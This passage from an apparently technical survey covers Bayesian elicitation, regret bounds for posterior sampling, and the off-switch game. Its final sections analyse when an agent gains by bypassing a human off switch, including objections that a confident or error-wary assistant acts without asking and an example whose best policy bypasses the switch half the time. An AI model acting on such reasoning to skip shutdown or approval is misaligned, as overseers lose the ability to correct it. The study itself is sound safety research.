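where u is the person's utility and λ measures how reliable they are. If the utilities differ by 1/λ, the person picks the worse option about 27% of the time. If they differ by 5/λ, this happens less than 1% of the time.

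This changes which question the restaurant assistant should ask. If λ is set so that people choose correctly between the quiet and lively places 80% of the time, someone who wants quiet would choose correctly between the quiet and mixed places only 60% of the time, because for them those two differ by only 3. Someone who wants a lively evening would choose correctly between the quiet and mixed places 73% of the time. Both questions were worth 3 with reliable answers, but now asking about the quiet and mixed places would be worth about 0.32, compared with 1.0 for asking about the quiet and lively ones.

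### Elicitation without a prior

All these calculations need a prior, and often nobody has interviewed 51 similar people. One alternative is minimax regret, which needs only a list or range of possible reward functions and no probabilities. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) build it up from ordinary regret, given here for an option x and a set W of possible reward functions w:

- maximum regret of x = the largest regret from choosing x, over all w in W
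- minimax regret = the smallest maximum regret that any option achieves

In the restaurant example, the maximum regret is 10 for each of the quiet and lively places and 3 for the mixed place. The mixed place is therefore the minimax choice, with a minimax regret of 3. The minimax regret here equals the largest EVPI under any prior. To evaluate a question, the program calculates the minimax regret that would remain after each possible answer and uses the largest value. Asking about the evening would reduce the minimax regret from 3 to 0 if the answer is reliable.

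Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* compares several ways of choosing standard gambles to reduce minimax regret in as few questions as possible. Viappiani and Boutilier describe a simple method in which the person compares the current minimax choice with the option that would make them regret that choice most.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) extended the approach to the reward function of an MDP. Questions about rewards are harder in an MDP because people may confuse a state's immediate reward with its usefulness for reaching other states. For example, someone might say they like waiting at a bus stop when they only like where the bus takes them.

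Minimax regret has the advantage of limiting the loss for every person whose reward function is in W, not just the average loss over a prior that may be wrong. It is also easy to update, because each answer removes some reward functions from W, so minimax regret can never rise after an answer. The EVPI can rise, for example when an answer lowers the assistant's confidence in "quiet" from 90% to 70%.

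Minimax regret treats remote possibilities like likely ones, which is the case for using a prior. If the assistant were 99% sure that the person wanted quiet, the quiet place would be worth 9.9 on average, but minimax regret would still favour the mixed place, worth 7. Errors in people's answers are an even greater problem. If people are right 80% of the time, neither answer rules out either taste, so W stays the same, the minimax regret remains 3, and the question has no value by this measure. With the prior, it is worth 1.0. Treating the answers as certain would make the question useful again, but the assistant would lose the guarantee. Viappiani and Boutilier consider the main limitation of minimax regret to be that it cannot handle errors naturally, but they recommend neither approach over the other. They prove that the best recommendation set is a best query under minimax regret too.

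### Language-model agents that decide when to ask

A person might ask a language-model agent to book a flight to London without mentioning a budget, a preferred departure time or a view on stopovers. There are too many possible preferences to write down a prior by hand. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore have the language model estimate the quantities in the EVSI formula.

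Before each decision, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It assigns probabilities to a list of things the person might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is if the person wants a particular thing, and averages these estimates over its current beliefs.
4. It imagines receiving each answer, estimates its new beliefs, and calculates what its best action would then be worth.
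5. It asks the question with the highest EVSI minus cost, or acts if that difference is not positive.

Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, two models from 2025, in four domains:

- Guessing one of 100 animals from yes-or-no answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess.
- Diagnosing one of 15 diseases in cases from real conversations between doctors and patients, with a reward of 10.
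- Recommending one of three flights to a user whose choices in five earlier rounds the agent could see.
- Buying a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers had removed details from the request. Another model scored the purchase from 0 to 1.

The agent was compared with four baselines: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask if unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

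The method takes the reward into account, whereas a confidence threshold does not. Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by 0.05 and raises the chance of a correct answer by 3 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.03 in the animal game, so the agent should skip the question, but 0.30 in the diagnosis task, so the agent should ask it. In one animal game from the paper, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold asked 17 questions, while the agent using the method guessed the animal correctly after 8. In a medical case, the threshold agent stopped after 9 questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the other agent asked 13 and got it right.

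Dong and colleagues report gains of up to 1.36 utility points on the animal and medical tasks with Gemini-2.5-Flash. They measured these gains against the best baseline, after trying different settings for each cost. The reported totals match a score for ten animal games plus one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

| Cost per question | Agent using EVSI | Best baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
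| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence threshold) | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence threshold) | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always five questions) | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence threshold) | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) | −0.96 |

The gain of 1.36 may not be very robust. In another table in the paper, for the same model, tasks and cost, the agent scored 4.05 and the best baseline 3.79, a difference of only 0.26. With GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, the agent scored 14.14, well above the best confidence threshold (11.49) but slightly below a baseline that asked 20 questions about each animal and 10 about each patient (14.40).

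The advantage was clearer for flights. At a cost of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 earned an average reward of 0.36 after 1.49 questions, while a fixed-number baseline needed four questions to earn the same. In the shop, the agent only tied with the best baseline at that cost, and at a cost of 0.05 it scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 for never asking. The method's practical advantage is that it needs no new threshold for each task, but someone still has to set the cost of a question. Dong and colleagues chose these costs themselves and did not measure how much questions bother people.

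An agent with accurate probabilities that asked only when the expected gain exceeded the cost would do at least as well on average as one that never asked. The loss at a cost of 0.20 therefore suggests that the agent overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues compared the models' stated probabilities with how often the models were right, and found a reasonable match for animals but a weaker one for diseases.

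The value of a question in the animal game can also be calculated exactly. If n animals are equally likely, a guess is right with probability 1/n. A yes-or-no question that splits them into two groups raises this probability to 2/n on average, whatever the sizes of the groups. The first question about 100 animals is therefore worth only 0.01. At a cost of 0.05 per question, an agent that used exact probabilities and looked one question ahead would never start asking, like the program in Boutilier's ring example. But GPT-4.1 asked 11.46 questions per game at that cost, and in the paper's example the agent valued a question at 0.26 after learning only that the animal was a mammal. With 15 equally likely diseases and a reward of 10, the exact value of a first question is 0.67, close to the agent's estimate of 0.6 at the same stage of the medical example.

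In the animal game, the overestimate probably helped when the penalty for asking a question was small, because it kept the agent asking until the answers became useful. With a larger penalty, the same error would make the agent ask too many questions.

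## Regret bounds for learning by trial (from 2013)

Finding the minimum Bayesian regret exactly means solving the Bellman equation over beliefs, which is feasible only for small problems. For larger problems, researchers prove an upper bound on the Bayesian regret of a simple algorithm. The best possible learner has no more Bayesian regret than that algorithm, so the bound also applies to the minimum. Much of this work concerns posterior sampling, which is simple to run and analyse.

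### Posterior sampling in an MDP

At a single dinner, posterior sampling draws a taste and books the matching place. In an MDP, it draws a whole MDP, with its own rewards and transition probabilities. Strens proposed this in 2000 as a practical method without a guarantee, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for it. Time runs in episodes of τ steps, and every episode begins from the same distribution over starting states. In each episode, the agent

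1. draws one MDP from its posterior,
2. computes the best policy for that MDP,
3. follows the policy until the episode ends, and
4. updates its posterior with everything it saw.

Keeping one draw for a whole episode helps when a reward is far away. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem, six states form a row. The agent starts at the left end, where it can earn a small reward. A much larger reward is at the right end, but the agent must swim against a current to reach it, and many attempts fail. An agent that drew a new MDP at every step might keep turning back.

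If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any prior the Bayesian regret over T steps is at most of the order of

τ|S| √(|A|T log(|S||A|T)),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Leaving aside the logarithm, the total grows with √T, so the average loss per step halves each time T quadruples.

The proof starts from the observation that, given the agent's history, the true MDP and the sampled MDP have the same probability distribution. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) states this as the posterior sampling lemma. On average, the best achievable value in the true MDP, which the agent doesn't know, therefore equals the best value in the sampled MDP, which it has computed. So the expected regret of an episode is what the agent's policy would earn on average if the sampled MDP were the true one, minus what it earns on average in the true MDP.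 At the first dinner, the assistant expects 10 whichever taste it draws but earns 5.2 on average, so its expected regret is 4.8.

The rest of the proof shows that the samples come to resemble the true MDP. The difference between the two values is the sum, over all steps, of the errors in the rewards and transition probabilities of the action taken. After n tries of an action in a state, the error in its transition probabilities is of order √(|S|/n), ignoring logarithms, and the effect on later reward is up to τ times as large. Adding 1/√n over T steps, spread across |S||A| pairs of states and actions, gives a total of order √(|S||A|T). Multiplying this total by τ√|S| gives the bound.

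In simulations, posterior sampling does far better than this bound. Osband and colleagues compared it with UCRL2, an algorithm with a similar bound that plans for the most favourable MDP consistent with its data. In RiverSwim with episodes of 20 steps, posterior sampling had a regret of about 69 over 10,000 steps, and UCRL2 about 1,260. The bound's formula gives roughly 58,000 before its constant factor, but no agent can lose more than 10,000 when rewards are at most 1. The formula's value drops below T, the number of steps, only after about 450,000 steps. Comparing the simulations with the bound is rough, because the regret was measured in one fixed environment and the bound applies to an average over the prior. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) later removed a factor of √|S| from the bound, which is only 2.4 here.

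### Entropy and the information ratio

That bound doesn't depend on how much the agent knows at the start. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) proved a bound that is smaller when the agent starts with less uncertainty. Their setting is simpler than an MDP. The same K actions are available every time, earlier actions don't change what later ones yield, and the agent can work out its reward from each outcome.

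Let A\* be the action that is best given the truth, and p(a) the probability that A\* is a. The entropy of A\* is

H(A\*) = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In the restaurant example, A\* is the quiet place with probability 0.6 and the lively place with probability 0.4, so H(A\*) is 0.673 nats. At even odds it would be 0.693, the maximum for two possibilities. If the assistant were 99% sure, it would be 0.056. Uncertainty about which wine the person likes adds nothing to H(A\*) if wine doesn't affect the booking.

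The mutual information between A\* and an observation is how much the observation lowers this entropy on average. A meal at the quiet or the lively place reveals the person's taste and so provides all 0.673 nats, while a meal at the mixed place provides none.

Russo and Van Roy connect regret to information through the information ratio,

Γₜ = (expected regret at step t)² / (information gained about A\* at step t).

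A small ratio means that the agent loses much only when it learns much. Write Iₜ for the information gained at step t, and suppose Γₜ never exceeds some number Γ. The bound then takes three steps:

1. By definition, the expected regret at step t is √(ΓₜIₜ), so the total is at most √Γ × (√I₁ + … + √I_T).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, √I₁ + … + √I_T is at most √(T × (I₁ + … + I_T)). The two are equal when the same amount of information arrives at every step. One nat spread evenly over 100 steps gives 100 × √0.01 = 10, while one nat that arrives all at once gives only 1. (Jensen's inequality takes care of averaging over the histories the agent might see.)
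3. The average gains add up to the total fall in entropy. Entropy cannot go below zero, so they sum to at most H(A\*).

Together, these give

Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ × H(A\*) × T).

It remains to find Γ. Posterior sampling chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one. Its expected regret is therefore a sum with one term for each action:

p(a) × (mean reward of a if a is best − mean reward of a overall).

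For the quiet place this is 0.6 × (10 − 6) = 2.4, and for the lively place it is 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.4, so the total is again 4.8. The square of a sum of K terms is at most K times the sum of their squares. The squared term for each option a reflects how much learning that a is best would change a's expected reward, and a large change means that trying a is informative.

Pinsker's inequality makes this precise. The relative entropy D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) measures how far distribution P is from distribution Q. For rewards between 0 and 1, the means under P and Q differ by at most √(D/2). Mutual information is itself an average of relative entropies, between what an action would yield if a particular action were best and what it yields overall. Hence the squared regret is at most K/2 times the information gained, so Γ ≤ K/2 and

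Bayesian regret ≤ √(½ · K · H(A\*) · T).

The bound includes the factor K because, in the worst case, trying one action reveals nothing about the others. If each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights, Russo and Van Roy replace K with d. Suppose an assistant must choose one of 1,000 restaurants on each of 100 evenings, with rewards between 0 and 1. H(A\*) is at most log 1,000, or 6.9, so the general bound on regret is 588, even though regret can't exceed 100. If the expected reward is a weighted sum of five known features of the restaurant, the bound falls to 42.

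When many options are similar, the agent may not need to find the best one. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) replaces the exact parameter with an approximate version that takes far less information to learn and still gives low regret. Researchers have kept using the information ratio, for example in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024).

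### How close the bound comes

For 100 dinners, the formula gives √(½ × 3 × 0.673 × 100) = 10.0 with rewards between 0 and 1, or about 100 in the units of the example. Posterior sampling actually loses 4.8, and the best learner loses 4.

Some of this gap is easy to close. Only actions that might be best have to be counted in K, which rules out the mixed place and lowers the bound to 82. A meal at either of the other two places also reveals what the other would have been like, and Russo and Van Roy prove that Γ is at most 1/2 in that case, which lowers the bound to 58. Using the exact ratio for the first evening, 0.48²/0.673 = 0.34, lowers it to 48.

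The remaining factor of ten comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which allows for information arriving evenly over 100 evenings, with some regret on each. Here, all the information arrives on the first evening. The bound keeps growing with √T, reaching about 1,000 after 10,000 dinners, while the true losses stay at 4.8 and 4. For 11 dinners or fewer, the bound also exceeds the total EVPI (3 per dinner), which is an upper limit on the minimum Bayesian regret that requires no theorem.

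The bound is much closer to the actual loss when the evidence is noisy. Suppose one of two restaurants pleases the person on 55% of evenings and the other on 45%, either could be the better one, and a good evening is worth 10. A visit to either is equally informative, so the best learner always books the one that looks better. Over 100 evenings it loses about 26, and the bound is 83. If the rates are 50.5% and 49.5% and there are 10,000 evenings, it loses about 260, and the bound is 833. The total loss is larger because the smaller difference takes far longer to detect, even though each evening at the worse restaurant loses less.

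Russo and Van Roy cite a result that for every K and T there is some prior under which every learner loses at least √(KT)/20, so no general bound can grow more slowly than √T. For a given prior, though, the minimum loss may be far lower, as with the restaurants. They knew of no general lower bound that depends on the prior, so their theorem limits how much an agent can lose through ignorance but doesn't show that it must lose nearly that much.

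### Bounds on the minimum itself

Gouverneur and colleagues study the minimum Bayesian regret directly. They first prove that replacing the history with any summary of it, even a random one, cannot raise the best attainable reward (a data-processing inequality). An agent with the full history could produce the summary itself, using its own random numbers. Some fixed choice of those numbers gives at least as much reward as the average over all choices, so the agent can do at least as well without randomness.

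A hypothesis sampled from the posterior is one such summary, so the regret of posterior sampling is an upper bound on the minimum regret. In this version, the agent samples a new hypothesis at every step instead of once per episode.

They then bound the regret of posterior sampling by comparing two distributions at each step. One, Pₜ, describes the state and outcome that a clairvoyant agent would meet in the true world. The other, Qₜ, describes those that the sampling agent will meet, given its history. For rewards between 0 and 1,

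minimum Bayesian regret ≤ Σ E[√(½ D(Pₜ‖Qₜ))],

where the sum runs over the T steps. A second bound uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between outcomes, the minimum is at most L times the sum of the expected Wasserstein distances. For bounded rewards one can count any two different outcomes as a distance of 1 apart. Pinsker's inequality then shows that the Wasserstein bound is never worse than the first.

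Both bounds add up the differences step by step, so neither spreads the information evenly over time. On the first evening, only the clairvoyant agent is certain of the person's taste. To match its belief, the assistant would have to shift a probability of 0.4 if the person wants quiet and 0.6 if they want a lively evening. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 4.8 in the example's units. From the second evening on, the difference is zero.

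| For 100 dinners | Value |
|---|---|
| Entropy bound, all three places | 100 |
| Entropy bound, two places that can be best | 82 |
| Same, when each meal reveals both | 58 |
| Relative-entropy bound | 5.7 |
| Wasserstein bound | 4.8 |
| Actual regret of posterior sampling | 4.8 |
| Minimum Bayesian regret | 4 |

Evaluating the sharper bounds requires the observations and posterior beliefs that posterior sampling would produce at every step, whereas the entropy bound requires only K, T and H(A\*). Gouverneur and colleagues show that loosening the Wasserstein bound yields the formulas of Russo and Van Roy.

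A simple formula is harder to find for MDPs, where the "action" is a whole policy. In *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Lu and Van Roy (2019) point out that information about the best policy is hard to quantify, so they measure what the agent learns about the entire MDP instead. Under certain priors, with independent beliefs about each state and action, posterior sampling has a Bayesian regret bound of order τ√(T × I), ignoring logarithms, where I is the total information the agent gains about the MDP. The bound is smaller for an agent that already knows the MDP well, because it has less left to learn.

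In general I is at most of order |S|²|A|, which gives the 2013 bound again, τ|S|√(|A|T). Lu and Van Roy conjecture that I is at most of order |S||A|, which would match the 2016 improvement. But I also counts information about facts that don't affect the best policy, like the taste in wine, and this can raise the bound without raising the regret.

### Choosing actions by the ratio

The three-step argument works for any algorithm. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the information ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about the best action. An agent could therefore try to keep this ratio as low as possible, and *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives a method for doing so. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities to minimise the ratio, which is the square of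 its expected regret divided by the expected information gain.

For the first dinner, with the tasting menu from earlier included, the ratios in the example's units are:

| Booking | Expected regret | Information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet place | 4 | 0.673 | 23.8 |
| Lively place | 6 | 0.673 | 53.5 |
| Mixed place | 3 | 0 | infinite |
| Tasting menu | 3.5 | 0.673 | 18.2 |
| Posterior sampling's random choice | 4.8 | 0.673 | 34.2 |

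Information-directed sampling chooses the tasting menu when there is one and the quiet place otherwise. Each choice is optimal in its case if at least one more dinner will follow. Its information ratio Γ is never higher than that of posterior sampling with the same beliefs. The limits on Γ that Russo and Van Roy proved for posterior sampling, such as K/2, therefore also apply to information-directed sampling, as do the entropy bounds that follow from them.

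Russo and Van Roy list three kinds of information that other methods handle badly. The first is indirect information, which concerns actions other than the one taken, as in the tasting menu example. The second is cumulating information, such as the advice of two friends who are each right 60% of the time. One friend's answer has an EVSI of zero, but it provides 0.019 nats about A\*, so their method gives it some credit. The third is irrelevant information, such as the taste in wine, which gets no credit. In their simulations, the method also beat posterior sampling on standard problems where posterior sampling was already known to do well.

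It still considers only one observation at a time. A coded message and its key each provide zero nats on their own, so the agent would give up no reward to get either, no matter how valuable the two were together. It also ignores how many steps remain. With only one dinner, it would book the quiet place and lose 4, even though the mixed place would lose only 3.

A lower ratio does not guarantee a lower regret, either. If the mixed place were worth 9 and there were no tasting menu, the lowest ratio would come from booking the quiet place with probability 1/3 and the mixed place otherwise. The assistant would keep choosing this way until it booked the quiet place. It would book the mixed place twice on average before then, losing 1 each time, and lose another 4 on average at the quiet place, for a total of about 6 over many dinners. Posterior sampling would still lose 4.8.

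### From an average to a worst case

All these bounds average over the prior, so an agent in a world it thought unlikely may lose much more. If the assistant gives "quiet" a probability of 0.99, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling over 100 dinners is about 0.2, but the regret is 9.9 if the person wants a lively evening. Osband and colleagues show that the regret in any group of MDPs is at most the Bayesian regret divided by the group's prior probability, so here it is at most 0.198/0.01 = 19.8.

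A learning agent's minimax regret, which needs no prior, is the lowest worst-case regret over all θ that any policy can guarantee, including policies that make random choices. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* links it to the minimum Bayesian regret under the worst prior. Both can be seen as results of a game in which the environment tries to maximize regret and the agent tries to minimize it. The agent commits to a policy before the environment picks θ in the minimax case, while the environment commits to a prior before the agent picks its policy in the Bayesian case. Moving second can only help, so the minimax regret is at least as high as the minimum Bayesian regret under the worst prior.

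The paper proves that the two are equal if regret is bounded and there are finitely many states, actions and possible values of θ. The result extends to continuous problems if the set of possible θ is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and regret varies continuously with θ.

For one dinner, both are 3. For ten dinners, the minimum Bayesian regret under the worst prior is 5. An assistant without a prior can also guarantee a regret of 5 by tossing a fair coin on the first evening to choose between the quiet and the lively place. Without the coin, it could not guarantee a regret below 10, because any place it tries first might be the wrong one.

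H(A\*) is at most log K, so the minimum Bayesian regret is at most √(½ · K · log K · T) under every prior. By duality, the same bound holds for the minimax regret, which does not depend on a prior. This is within a factor of about √(log K) of the known lower bound. When the agent sees a new situation each time, independent of its earlier actions, the paper derives a rate of √(KT log N), where N is the number of possible values of θ.

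Duality guarantees that a good policy exists, but not that posterior sampling with an ordinary prior is that policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same point about the 2013 theorem, which does not rule out hard MDPs where posterior sampling learns too slowly. It lists three later algorithms, SOS-PSRL, OPSRL and Bayes-UCBVI, that combine posterior sampling with optimism and have tight bounds even for the worst MDP.

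### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The √T bounds require that the agent can recover from a bad choice. Suppose instead that the assistant has to buy a season ticket on the first evening, which fixes where the person eats on all T evenings. One meal at the quiet or the lively place still reveals the person's taste, but the assistant can no longer act on it. The best ticket is for the mixed place, with a regret of 3 per evening, while posterior sampling has a regret of 4.8 per evening. The minimum Bayesian regret is therefore 300 over 100 evenings and grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can achieve a √T bound here.

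The information-ratio argument fails from the second evening on. An assistant that bought the wrong ticket has nothing left to learn but still loses 10 every evening, so its ratio is infinite. The bounds of Gouverneur and colleagues cover this problem because they compare states as well as outcomes. But the clairvoyant agent and the sampling agent hold different tickets with probability 0.48 on every later evening, so the Wasserstein bound keeps rising by 4.8 per evening.

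Osband and colleagues exclude such cases by using episodes. If the ticket lasted ten evenings and the assistant could then choose again, it could buy a quiet ticket first and make no mistakes after that. Its average regret over 100 evenings would be 40, all from the first ticket, instead of 300. That 40 is ten times the loss of 4 in the original problem, and the factor τ in the 2013 bound allows for this kind of increase.

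The other common assumption is that the agent can always get back to where it was. UCRL2's bound for learning without episodes is of order D|S|√(|A|T), where D is the diameter of the MDP. The diameter is the longest expected travel time from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. If the agent can enter a state that it can never leave, D is infinite and the bound is useless.

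Osband and colleagues argue that most practical problems fit the episodic form. This is plausible for games and simulations, which can be restarted, but less so for an assistant that might delete someone's only copy of a file, because starting a new episode would not restore the file.

An irreversible choice need not cause much regret if the agent can learn before making it. Suppose the assistant can spend the first evening asking the person what they want, with no dinner that night, and buy the ticket the next day. If the answer is always correct, the assistant loses 10 in total, however many evenings follow. This is the best policy for four or more evenings, so the minimum Bayesian regret stays at 10. An assistant that uses posterior sampling never asks, because asking is not the best action under either hypothesis, so it still loses 480 over 100 evenings.

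## Reward uncertainty as a reason to accept correction (from 2016)

An agent that asks a question still decides what to do with the answer. A person may also want to switch the agent off. An agent that is sure of its reward has a reason to prevent this, because it can collect no more reward once it is off. In 2016, a group at the University of California, Berkeley argued that uncertainty about the reward could remove this reason. If the agent does not know what the person wants, the person's decision to switch it off is evidence of what they want, and the agent may collect more reward by letting them do it.

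### Assistance games

The argument builds on a model from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour, usually on the assumption that they act as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a game between a person and an agent, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function θ. The agent has a prior over θ and sees everything the person does. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises expected total reward.

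In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the agent makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. With no evidence, the agent should make 50 of each, for a value of 50. If it knew θ, it would earn 67.8 on average, so the EVPI is 17.8. If the person makes two of whichever item they prefer, the agent makes 90 of the same kind and earns 67.5 on average, so this demonstration has an EVSI of 17.5.

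The person can do slightly better by teaching. If they make two staples at θ = 0.49, those are worth 1.02 to them, and the agent responds with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the agent responds with 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, so neither needs a separate reward for doing so.

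Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to a single POMDP, and that the players need only consider the current state and the agent's posterior. This POMDP is still hard to solve, because at each step the planner must choose what the person would do under every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor. Its method also works for people who are not perfectly rational.

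### The off-switch game

In a second paper, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to one decision. The agent is considering an action that is worth U to the person. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes it, Nature draws U at random, and the person knows the result but the agent does not. The agent has three choices:

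- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a value of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the agent off, for a value of 0.

A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. The best the agent can do without the person is to act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to wait is

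Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the clairvoyant value and the second is the best value without information, so Δ is the EVPI. The person reveals only whether U is positive, which is all the agent needs to choose between acting and stopping. Δ is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem that information has non-negative expected value.

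If U has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. With σ = 1, the incentive is about 0.40 at μ = 0, 0.083 at μ = 1 and 0.0085 at μ = 2. An agent that expects its action to do good still gains by waiting, but the gain shrinks quickly as its confidence grows. Even a small cost of asking can then outweigh it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the theorem needs feedback to be free. At μ = 2, a cost of 0.01 is enough to make the agent act without asking.

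The agent must also believe that the person's decision depends on U. If it expected the switch to be triggered at random, waiting would sometimes yield U and sometimes 0, so the expected value of waiting couldn't exceed that of the better choice between acting and stopping.

### How much human error the agent can tolerate

Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the EVPI is 0.3. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the value of U, waiting is worth

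1.4(1 − e) − 0.3e = 1.4 − 1.7e.

This falls below 1.1 when e exceeds 0.3/1.7, or about 17.6%. In general, every mistake loses the absolute value of U, either by blocking something good or by allowing something bad. Waiting therefore pays only if the error rate is below

EVPI / E[|U|].

For the normal distributions above, this limit is 50% at μ = 0, 7.1% at μ = 1 and 0.42% at μ = 2. A confident agent has little to gain from waiting and a lot to lose from a mistaken shutdown, so it tolerates very few errors.

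Only mistaken shutdowns can give this agent a reason to bypass the switch. If the person errs only by allowing bad actions, waiting is never worse than acting at once, because someone who allows everything gives the same result as no switch. The agent would tolerate mistaken shutdowns of up to 21% of good actions if the person made no other errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. For their general analysis they use the same logistic model of error as Viappiani and Boutilier. The person allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−λU)), and for a normal U the incentive becomes

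Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess).

Here π′ is the slope of π, so the first term measures how strongly the person's decision responds to U. The second term is what the agent would lose if someone overruled it at random just as often as the person does. With σ = 1 and λ = 1, the agent should wait if μ = 0, where Δ is 0.21, and act at once if μ = 1, where Δ is −0.13.

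A designer might give an agent more uncertainty than the evidence justifies to make it more willing to wait. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of a robot sold to customers with varying tastes, this extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful. The average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and the loss from extra uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

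### Objections to the theorem's assumptions

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) disputes several assumptions, starting with perfect human judgement. For example, an assistant might think a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who never errs is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the EVPI is only 0.5. Each user error loses the absolute value of the booking, which averages 41, so the assistant should stop asking once the error rate passes 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Neth thinks this much error is realistic, since an assistant can mishear people, and people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves. For any error rate above zero, a confident enough assistant will go ahead without asking.

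This does not contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that waits gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway, as well as learning the answer. With an error rate of 2%, asking and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as not asking, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever the user said. Asking and obeying is worth slightly less, at 39.7.

Neth also questions whether the agent would value learning, since it may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Some philosophers defend decision rules that depart from expected utility by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent following such a rule may refuse free evidence because it might be misleading. An agent may also doubt its own updating. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it, and Neth argues that any chance of a faulty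 update can make refusing information rational in some situations.

Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior ought to go ahead when it has good reason to think the person is mistaken. If the prior is correct, acting without asking also loses at most the EVPI (0.5 in the hotel example) on average. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people when designers cannot specify the reward correctly, and Neth sees no reason to think that specifying a prior over rewards is any easier. Neth adds that even if failures from a wrong prior are rare, a single one could be irreversible.

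Garber and colleagues still assume that the person is rational, but not that the person knows everything the agent knows. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, 1.0 or 2.0. Only the person knows which version is running, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

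| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person has 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Person has 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the agent runs code for 1.0 immediately and waits only with code for 2.0. The person then knows that any request is for 2.0 code and allows it only on version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So under the best policy the agent bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is rational and both want the same thing.

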